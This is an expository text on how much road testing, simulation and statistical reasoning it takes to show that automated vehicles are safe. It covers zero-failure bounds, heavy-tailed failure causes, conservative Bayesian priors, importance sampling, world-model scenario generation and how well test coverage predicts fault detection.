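A taxi company could try to avoid sorting traffic into classes by driving its taxis through the city's ordinary traffic and counting failures. With enough driving, rare situations will turn up about as often as they really occur, whether or not anyone has named them. Statisticians have calculated how much driving this takes, and showing that deaths are rare enough takes more than most companies could do before launch.

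### The zero-failure bound

The formula for how long to wait for a rare class also works when the rare event is a failure. If the trials, such as encounters in traffic, are independent, a system that fails with probability *p* or more has at most a 5% chance of getting through about 3/*p* of them without a failure. A company that sees no failures in that many trials can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below *p*. The chance that the system is good enough also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so it may not be 95%. For example, if every system a company tests is slightly too dangerous, every one that passes is too dangerous.

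If harm occurs at a constant rate, the company needs about 3/λ hours of driving without harm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ per hour. In its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour as an indicative target for putting them on the market. It based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. Showing with the same confidence that a vehicle meets the target takes about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles running 20 hours a day would need just over four years.

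One death in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and a second would raise it to 63 million. Even a system that causes deaths at half the target rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million hours without any. A system exactly at the target rate would cause three deaths on average in those hours.

The bound also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But if low sun blinds the camera in one frame, it will probably blind it in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this dependence with a second unknown, Λ, the probability that the software fails on a run if it failed on the previous one. If Λ is 0.9, failures come in streaks of ten on average. For the same overall failure rate, these streaks start only about a tenth as often as independent failures would occur,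 so the company needs about 30/p failure-free runs instead of 3/p.

### Why test driving alone takes too long

Aviation engineers faced this problem before the car industry did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait over a million years on average for one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli assumed that the tests reproduce operating conditions and that the probability of failure per input stays constant. If it varies, they argue, the software needs even more testing.

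They also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A taxi company also assumes independence if it multiplies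 the failure probability of its cameras by that of its laser scanners, but thick fog can impair both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayes' theorem to ask what an observer should expect after a trouble-free test. They assumed a constant failure rate, tests that represent real use, and an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is

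t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 million trouble-free hours, an observer with no prior reason to trust a system would give it only a 50% chance of running another 30 million hours without failure. Good reasons to trust the system could raise that estimate. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure before testing began.

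The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). Human driving in America led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the zero-failure bound an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Their calculation assumes that the car and its use stay the same, and it uses only evidence from driving.

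On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400 years "silly" because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation is about whether to allow mass operation. A company can't justify launching a mass fleet with mileage that the fleet hasn't yet driven, although fleets in service can provide evidence later. He compared this to certifying a new airliner, where the good record of airliners in general doesn't show whether the new type is one of the rare dangerous ones.

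Counting crashes instead of deaths shortens the test considerably. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Crash rates can stand in for death rates if the automated car has the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that almost never rear-ends another but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian could have fewer crashes than human drivers and cause more deaths.

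Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles on quiet suburban roads would satisfy the formula but give little evidence of how the cars would perform in a city centre at night. Testers who drive at random therefore don't need a list of classes, but they must still choose representative places and times to drive.

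### Known classes and the unseen share

A company can also test known classes directly, which is faster than waiting for them on the road. The sum of exposures *w* times harm rates *f* then needs one more term, for classes the company hasn't seen. If the exposures are shares of encounters, *u* is the unseen share and *f*ᵤ is the probability of serious harm in an encounter of an unseen class, the overall probability of serious harm per encounter is

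R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K + u·fᵤ

Suppose the risks from the tested classes add up to 10⁻⁷. If one encounter in 1,000 belongs to an unseen class, and the system causes harm in one in 100 of those, the last term is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the total for the tested classes. Halving the risk in every tested class would then reduce the overall risk by about 0.5%.

To bring the last term down to 10⁻⁷, the company could reduce the unseen share to one in 100,000 or make the system fail in only one in 10,000 unseen situations. It can estimate the unseen share from recordings with the Good-Turing method, but it can't write tests for classes it doesn't know about. To demonstrate the lower failure probability by driving, it would need 30,000 encounters from outside its list without serious harm. These make up one encounter in 1,000, so it would have to drive through about 30 million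 encounters in total (3/10⁻⁷), the same number it would have needed without any classes.

Classes save more time where the company knows what to test. If cut-ins on wet roads make up one encounter in 10,000, they contribute less than 10⁻⁷ to the total as long as the system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Showing this takes 3,000 successful tests, whereas waiting for 3,000 such cut-ins on the road would take 30 million encounters. The tests have to be a random draw from the cut-ins that really occur, because 3,000 mild ones would show little about the severe ones. (Importance sampling, which runs dangerous cases more often and corrects for it, can reduce the number of simulated tests further.)

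Common classes are hard to prove safe by testing alone. Following another car on a dry afternoon might make up half of all encounters, and it would take about 15 million tests to show that it contributes less than 10⁻⁷. Companies usually run fewer because they have other reasons to think such driving is nearly harmless, such as long following distances and a simple task. These reasons are often good, but they come from engineering judgement, and a safety case should present them as such.

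### The heavy tail

How quickly the unseen share falls depends on how many different causes the surprises have. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives two examples in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles. The surprises have 100 equally common causes in one example and 100,000 in the other.

| | 100 causes | 100,000 causes |
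|---|---|---|
| How often each cause occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Causes seen during testing | All of them, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Share of surprises removed by fixing one cause | 1% | 0.001% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every cause seen | Almost no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

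With 100,000 causes, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful repairs improve the vehicle by only 1%. The improvement is also 1% for a less mature vehicle that meets a surprise every 1,000 miles and drives a million test miles. Koopman calls a distribution with so many rare causes a heavy tail.

A company can tell which example it resembles by counting how often causes repeat. With 100 causes, it would probably have seen them all within the first 500 or so surprises. With 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would have a cause seen only once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise has a new cause would be about 99%. If the company fixes causes as it finds them, it should instead check whether surprises become less frequent.

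Koopman's examples show what a heavy tail would do, but they are not evidence that driving has one, and he put a question mark after the term on one of his slides. There is some evidence of a heavy tail in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. They also analysed a command and control system under test, where the mean time to failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures while the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. Programmers tend to find the common faults first, so each later fix improves the software less.

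The examples also assume that each repair removes exactly one cause. Retraining a network to recognise a mattress on the road might help it recognise sofas too, and then 100,000 causes would behave more like a few thousand. But retraining can also fail to fix the case it was meant for. Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, suspects that this is a particular problem for end-to-end systems, though he calls this speculation. A company would have to test each repair on related cases kept out of the training data.

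If a company can't find most of the causes, it can try to make surprises less harmful. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that vehicles need to detect when something is new to them and stay safe anyway. This lowers *f*ᵤ rather than *u*. If the taxi in the earlier example recognised 90% of the unseen situations that would have led to harm and stopped safely, the last term would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which is still ten times the risk from all the tested classes.

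Robotaxi companies now use remote human assistants for much of this work. Koopman thinks the technology isn't viable for general use without them, but he points out that the vehicle has to detect when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they weren't trained for. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene, possibly tens of seconds, which is too long if, for example, a ladder is sliding off the car ahead.

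### Starting with prior evidence

The calculations so far mostly assume that nothing is known about the vehicle's failure rate except what driving reveals. Strigini considers this unrealistic, since nobody would put a vehicle on the road without taking many precautions first. Bayes' theorem lets a company combine evidence from those precautions with the results of driving. But the usual method requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and analysts may choose one because it makes the mathematics convenient. The shape of that distribution can then add confidence that nobody has justified.

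Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, present a variant of conservative Bayesian inference, a method meant to avoid this. The company states only the beliefs it can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour". The analyst then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

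In a simple version, the company has prior confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a higher rate *p*. The worst case places the favourable part of the belief exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, where a bad system is most likely to get through the test. After *t* hours without a failure, the company's confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

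The table applies this to the EU target, with *p* = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸. It shows how much fatality-free driving the company needs to reach 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Hours without a death | Time for 1,000 vehicles at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 33 million | 4.5 years |
| 74% | 21 million | 2.9 years |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 1.1 years |
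| 95% | 0 | None |

Strong prior evidence can therefore save years of testing, but with weak prior evidence the company may need more than the 30 million hours of the zero-failure bound. In the last row, the company needs no driving because it already had the confidence it wanted. The company also needs prior confidence that the rate is below the target by some margin. If it is 90% sure only that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷, the target itself, no amount of trouble-free driving can raise its worst-case confidence above 90%, because the analyst has to consider bad systems that may be only negligibly worse than the good ones.

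The source of the prior confidence, then, matters a great deal. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources and found most of them weak for software. One such source is a developer's good record. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* past uses, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, and it takes 18 to reach 95%. Each past product would also need a record long enough to show that it was a success, and nobody has a good measure of how similar a new product is to the old ones.

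A mathematical proof can establish that a design has some property, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out hazards such as a mattress on the road. Mechanical engineers can build in a margin by making a part stronger than it needs to be. This rarely works for software, which has no comparable measure of stress. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning also rules out most established methods of gaining assurance. Learned systems therefore need road evidence the most, and they often have the weakest grounds for a strong prior.

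Much of an automated vehicle's prior would have to come from scenario tests, so the prior can be no better than the choice of scenarios. The 74% in the table is the confidence of someone who is 95% sure of each of the six premises linking passing the tests to being safe in the city. That figure is generous here, because passing the tests would also have to imply a rate as low as 10⁻⁸. The company also can't count the same evidence twice. If test drives persuaded its engineers that the taxi was safe, it can't use those drives again as the trouble-free hours.

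A small doubt about the prior can matter more than the low failure probability it contains. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who claims a failure probability but is not certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99.9% sure that a system fails less than once in ten million encounters. If the system could be arbitrarily bad when the expert is wrong, the most cautious estimate assumes that it would then fail every time, which gives an overall failure probability of about one in 1,000. To justify a lower estimate, the expert needs evidence about how bad the system could be if the main argument is wrong.

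### When the software changes

All of these methods assume that the system stays the same throughout testing. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that software updates, perhaps weekly, and changes in the environment can each invalidate earlier experience. A thousand vehicles running 20 hours a day accumulate 140,000 hours in a week. If only the hours since the last update count, a week without a death shows at best that the death rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a limit over 200 times the EU target.

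Even an update that fixes a fault can make the system less safe. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that the only apparent way to be highly confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. In conventional software, an engineer may be able to show that a change affects only one module, but this is much harder to show for a retrained network.

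Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a company's evidence would be too weak even if every mile counted, arguing about which miles count won't make it strong enough. The calculation is therefore a good reply to exaggerated claims, though it doesn't help a company whose total mileage would be sufficient but covers 50 versions of the software.

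Such a company could argue that each new version is at least as safe as the last. Suppose it has 95% confidence that one version meets the target, and is 99% sure that the next update does no harm. It can then claim at least 94% confidence in the new version before that version has driven anywhere. But the doubts add up with each update, so after 52 weekly updates its guaranteed confidence would be down to 43%, not counting what it learned from driving in the meantime. The research on conservative Bayesian inference has since addressed changes in a car or its use, and Strigini reports that strong claims remain hard to prove.

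Another approach measures how performance changes with each update. Zhao and colleagues modeled this change using 51 months of data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the system, from public road tests by Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Disengagements are common enough to show a trend, unlike deaths. But fewer disengagements don't guarantee fewer deaths, and a model fitted to past updates can't rule out that the next update will make performance worse.

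EU rules require that when a vehicle records a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, the record must identify the software version that was running. An analyst can then compare events before and after an update, although for rare events there may be nothing to compare for years. In the meantime, the main evidence that an update is harmless is that the new version passes the old scenario tests, which can't detect whether the vehicle has become worse at handling situations they don't cover.

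## Simulated searches for rare and dangerous scenarios

A simulator lets a taxi company test each new software version in millions of situations before it reaches a road, including situations too dangerous to stage with real people. The company can use the simulator to find failures or to estimate how often they will occur. People often confuse these aims, but a method that works well for one can be useless for the other. The company can search for failures in any situation that could happen, but to estimate their frequency it also has to know how often each situation occurs in traffic.

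Research has mostly pursued the first aim. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers on methods for finding such scenarios. The largest group, 45 papers, searched the parameter ranges of logical scenarios. Only nine of these used realistic distributions for the parameters. The others treated every value in a range as equally likely, so a cut-in with a 10-metre gap counted as much as one with a 50-metre gap.

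### How a search finds failures

In most searches, an algorithm picks one value from each range of the logical scenario, a simulator runs the driving software in the resulting situation, and the algorithm scores how close the vehicle came to harm. It then uses the scores to choose the next values, and the process repeats. Suppose the minimum time to collision is 2.5 seconds when another vehicle cuts in with a 30-metre gap, and 1.4 seconds when the gap is 20 metres. A guided search will probably try shorter gaps next, whereas random sampling wouldn't use either result to choose the next gap.

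The scenarios a search can find depend on the score that guides it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a search guided by the time to collision with the vehicle ahead will miss collisions from the side. A cyclist squeezed against the kerb could be in great danger while the score indicates that the scenario is safe.

Other road users also act over time, and a single set of starting values can't describe a pedestrian who hesitates and then runs. Adaptive stress testing searches for a whole sequence of actions instead. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find the likeliest ways for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to allow a near mid-air collision. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search works as follows:

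1. At each time step, the algorithm chooses how each pedestrian accelerates and how large an error to add to the car's measurements of them.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrians, passes the faulty measurements to the driving software, and moves the car.
3. The algorithm loses points according to how unusual its choices were. The model of pedestrians assumes that they hold their course on average, so a sharp swerve costs more than walking straight on.
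4. If the time runs out without a collision, the algorithm loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
5. The algorithm repeats the scenario many times and adjusts its choices to lose fewer points.

The penalty for avoiding a collision is far larger than the others, so the algorithm learns to cause a collision, and then to cause one with the least unusual behaviour it can find. Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, with an older tree-search method. In one set-up, deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 simulator steps and tree search took 491 million. In another, the difference was only about twofold.

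In one of the three set-ups, the search exposed a weakness in the driving software, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. A designer could fix this by having the car track people beyond the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned and walked into the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for these collisions and saw nothing in them that would help a designer.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that such searches tend to produce unavoidable collisions and to rediscover the same types of failure. They built knowledge about driving into the search and obtained a more varied set of failures. Variety is important for a safety case because 1,000 simulated collisions may all have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the share of the scenario space that a search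 explores, the share of dangerous scenarios it finds, and the share of the system's underlying weaknesses it reveals. They consider the last the most important but found no explicit measure of it in the papers they reviewed.

### When a search finds nothing

If three million random encounters produced no collision, the zero-failure bound would put the collision probability below about one in a million. The bound doesn't apply to three million runs of a guided search, because the algorithm didn't draw them from traffic and each choice depended on earlier results. Most of the runs may have been slight variations of one cut-in that scored badly at the start, while the taxi's real weakness was recognising cyclists.

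A search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety if the algorithm usually finds failures when they exist. A company could check this by planting 20 known faults in a copy of its software and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 19, the company has some reason to trust the search, although engineers can only plant faults they have thought of.

A successful search doesn't provide a failure rate either. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest path to a collision, but the probability of a collision is the sum over all paths. Suppose the likeliest path has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other paths are each a tenth as likely. The total is then about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the probability of the path the search found.

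### Estimating how often failures occur

Importance sampling is the standard way to run mostly dangerous tests and still obtain a failure rate. Let *p*(x) be the probability of scenario *x* in traffic, and let *I*(x) be 1 if the taxi collides in it and 0 otherwise. The collision rate is

μ = Σ p(x)·I(x)

The tester draws scenarios from another distribution *q*, the proposal, which contains more danger than real traffic. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

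μ = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·I(x)

The tester can therefore run *n* scenarios drawn from *q*, give each collision the weight p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by *n*. A collision in a scenario that is 500 times as common in the tests as in traffic counts as 1/500 of a collision.

Suppose a taxi has two weaknesses, and the tester knows about both:

| Encounter | Share of traffic | Chance of collision | Share of tests | Weight per collision | Expected collisions in 10,000 tests |
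|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cut-in | 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 |
| Cyclist in low sun | 0.01% | 20% | 40% | 0.00025 | 800 |
| Everything else | 99.89% | 0% | 10% | 9.989 | 0 |

The cut-ins contribute 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 and the cyclists 800 × 0.00025 = 0.2. Dividing the total of 0.4 by 10,000 gives 40 collisions per million encounters, which is correct. The standard error is about 5%. Reaching the same precision with random encounters would take about 9 million tests.

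For the estimate to be right on average, selection probabilities must again be greater than zero, but *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that this applies only to scenarios in which a failure could really occur. The ideal proposal would contain only failures, in proportion to their frequency in traffic, and a single test would then give the exact answer. However, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) explains that constructing it requires the failure rate that the tester wants to estimate, so testers have to guess where the failures are.

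A bad guess can produce a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the tester doesn't know about the cyclists, devotes 90% of the tests to tight cut-ins, and leaves cyclists in low sun at their natural 0.01%. In 10,000 tests, the taxi will hit about 180 cars and meet about one such cyclist. There is an 82% chance that it hits no cyclists. In that case, the tester will report about 20 collisions per million, half the true rate, with a standard error of only about 7%. If the taxi does hit one cyclist, that collision has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 120 per million, three times the true rate. The method is right on average, but any single result is unlikely to be close to the true rate.

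Arief, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that the error can be much larger and just as hard to notice. In their example, a quantity follows the standard bell curve and the system fails if that quantity is above 4 or below −3, but the tester concentrates on high values. The true failure probability is about 0.0014. Tests drawn from a distribution centred on 4 will give an estimate of about 0.00003, more than 40 times too low, because the chance that any one test lands below −3 is around one in a trillion. Testers normally judge an estimate by how much the results vary, but here the variation does not reveal the error.

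To address this, they train a neural network to mark out the dangerous region, deliberately making it too large. They then place tests around the most likely point in each separate part of that region. This yields an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a single estimate. But the region is guaranteed to include every dangerous scenario only if, whenever a scenario causes a failure, more extreme ones do too, which may not be true for learned components.

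### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling becomes harder when many road users interact, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all their choices. Eight vehicles that each choose an action ten times a second make 800 choices in ten seconds. If the proposal makes each chosen action 1% less likely than in traffic, the weight of the drive is about 3,100. A few drives with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) that most importance sampling methods had therefore handled only short scenarios with few moving objects.

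A neural network could learn a better proposal, but it needs examples of danger. Liu and Feng call the shortage of such examples the curse of rarity. If only one example in a million contains useful information about crashes, the rest mainly add noise. They showed that, under a simplifying assumption, ignoring the useless examples reduces the variance of the learning signal to about a millionth of its original value. The examples kept must include near misses as well as crashes, since the network also has to learn how vehicles avoid crashing.

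Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They built a simulated traffic environment from recorded driving, then identified the moments when a crash could soon occur. They removed all other moments from the training data (99.3% of the time steps in one experiment) and joined the remaining ones together.

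A neural network learned from these data when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, and with what probability. Its reward put low variance in the final estimate ahead of a large number of crashes. At all other times the vehicles drove as they do in the recordings, so most choices had a weight of 1 and the product of the weights stayed manageable.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

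| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the shortest motorway test, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, and the weighted results agreed with these. This is a strong check on the overall crash rate but a weaker one on the types and severity of crashes, because 234 million drives contain only about 37 crashes at the measured rate. The check was worthwhile because one variant of their training method underestimated the crash rate.

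Nobody could have driven 20 million ordinary runs on the test tracks to make the same comparison. Feng and colleagues judged the precision of the track results from their variation. Arief and colleagues had shown that this variation can look acceptable even when a proposal misses a whole group of failures. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) also warns that importance sampling may not converge on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited. The track figures are therefore less convincing than the simulated ones, even though they show a much larger acceleration.

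The study also mainly covered moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers PEGASUS used to describe a road scene. It left factors such as weather to future work. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that they match the simulated ordinary traffic on average, which does not establish that this traffic matches real roads.

Members of the same group have since proposed using the method in a test that outside assessors can run without access to a vehicle's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine it with a kind of driving test in which the vehicle must handle ordinary and dangerous versions of predefined situations. They justify including the ordinary versions with a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions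 or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

That finding is a problem for any proposal that concentrates on dangerous scenarios. In the example with the two known weaknesses, only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests were ordinary encounters. If the taxi also collided in one in every 10,000 ordinary encounters, the true rate would be about 140 per million. But there would be a 90% chance that those 1,000 tests included no collision, in which case the estimate would stay at about 40 per million.

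### What has to be true of the simulator

Every importance sampling estimate depends on an exposure model, which supplies *p*(x). If cyclists in low sun are three times as common as the company's recordings suggest, the true rate in the example is 80 collisions per million, but the tests will still give 40, however many simulations are run. Exposure is hardest to measure for rare behaviour, and Liu and Feng warn that even a small absolute error there could be fatal. Zhang and colleagues add that data from human-driven cars may not reflect what automated vehicles will meet, because automated vehicles drive differently.

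Simulated road users also have to react realistically. The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic, so the car behind follows its old path even if the taxi now brakes earlier, and may drive into it. By contrast, the algorithm could steer Koren's pedestrians into the car, and their assumed habits took no account of the car's approach. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) measures realism by comparing the accelerations, relative speeds and times to collision of 1,715 simulated vehicles with those in the original recordings, over six-second episodes. A good match would support claims about common reactions, but not about something that one driver in a million does, because 1,715 vehicles will almost certainly include no such driver.

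Sensors are a further source of error. Many simulators give the driving software a list of nearby objects, sometimes with random errors added, so the software never has to recognise anything. These tests can show that the taxi brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has detected, but not that it would detect a person carrying a mattress. Simulated camera images do test recognition, but an artificial cyclist may be easier or harder for a network to recognise than a real one.

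Zhang and colleagues found that the search studies they reviewed generally hadn't tested whether scenarios that were dangerous in simulation were also dangerous in reality. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by driving a real car on real tracks among virtual vehicles. This tests the car's actual brakes and steering, but it provides little evidence about whether human drivers would behave like the virtual ones or whether the sensors would detect real vehicles.

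A fuller comparison would repeat the same concrete scenarios on a track with dummies and physical target vehicles. Suppose a company repeats 100 simulated failures and 100 simulated passes, and 40 of the failures don't recur while two of the passes become collisions. The 40 false alarms mostly waste engineers' time, but the two false passes undermine the safety case. Even if none of the 100 passes had become a collision, the zero-failure bound would allow a true collision rate of up to 3%. For a class of scenarios that makes up one encounter in 10,000, that is up to three collisions per million encounters.

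### Scenarios from generative world models

A world model for driving is a neural network that generates the video a vehicle's cameras would record next, given what they have just recorded and how the vehicle moves. *WorldLens* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which the driving software processes the generated video and chooses an action, the simulator updates the vehicle's position, and the world model generates the next frame. With *ZYT-World* (2026), a tester can also edit the roads, traffic lights and other road users to create situations that never happened. The carmaker Xiaomi feeds generated video to its own driving software, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026).

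The published scores for such models, including Xiaomi's benchmark results, often measure how closely the video resembles real footage. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists a benchmark showing that visual quality is different from success at a task. For a safety test, a realistic-looking truck that stops in half its real braking distance would be worse than a crudely drawn one that moves according to physics.

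The cause of a simulated crash can also be unclear. *WorldLens* judges the world model by the driving software's success, while a safety test would use that success to judge the software itself. If a generated car vanishes for half a second and the taxi then hits it, the video may be at fault. A company that wants to use the crash as evidence has to establish whether the software or the world model failed.

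Whether generated scenarios widen coverage depends on what was missing. Zhang and colleagues trace unknown dangerous scenarios to either an unknown factor or an unknown combination of known factors. World models are well suited to producing such combinations. If the training data contain cyclists, low sun and wet roads separately, a model may be able to combine them, which could expose a failure that no recording contains. The glare in the generated scene would still be a guess based on other scenes.

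New factors are harder to produce. *OpenLongTail* (2026) takes recordings of rare driving events and generates views of them from additional camera positions. This helps developers whose vehicles have a different set of cameras, but it adds no new events. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses real crash records to guide the traffic it generates, which should make the crashes more believable but also ties them to kinds of crash that have happened before.

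Language models may produce a wider range of scenarios because they learn from written descriptions of events that no driving log contains. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added road users controlled by language models to real recorded scenes and gave them instructions in words. The best current planners, the software that decides how a vehicle moves, had difficulty completing these scenarios safely, so the scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses. But their probability *p*(x) is unknown, so a company can't include them in an estimate of the failure rate until it has measured how often such events occur.

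As with estimates of the unseen share, a company could use later recordings to test whether generating scenarios widens its coverage. For example, it could train the model on data up to September and check whether the generated set includes the classes that first appear in October's recordings. If it includes most of them, the model has produced kinds of events that the company hadn't yet seen. If it includes hardly any, the model is probably recombining old data into combinations that don't occur in traffic.

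## Experiments on whether covered scenarios predict a learned system's failures

A test scenario from an expert, a recording or a world model is evidence about its class only if the taxi handles the other members of the class in much the same way. This assumption of similar handling is one of the six premises that link passing the tests to safety in the city. Engineers have long relied on it for ordinary software, and experiments give some idea of how far it holds for both ordinary software and learned systems.

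### Why one test could stand for many

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the vehicle brakes hard whenever the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. A cut-in at 1.4 seconds and one at 0.9 seconds take the same path through the code. A tester who tries values just above and just below 1.5, plus a few unusual values such as zero, has good reason to expect the same behaviour from the values in between. The tester can also read the rule and check that the input classes match its branches.

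A neural network has no such branches to read, and details that should make no difference can change what it does. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LMDrive, an open end-to-end autopilot. In simulation, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, it waited for both to pass. This was merely overcautious, but a tester who had put both situations in one class would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

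### Coverage and fault detection in ordinary software

Even in ordinary software, high coverage is weaker evidence of good testing than it seems. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests from those the developers had written, and measured the share of the code that each set ran. They then planted thousands of small faults in the programs, for example by reversing a condition, and counted how many each set detected.

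Test sets with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared sets of the same size, using a correlation that is 1 if coverage and fault detection rank the sets in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For the date-and-time library Joda Time, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one very similar to what aviation authorities require for the most critical software, predicted fault detection no better than counting the lines of code the tests ran.

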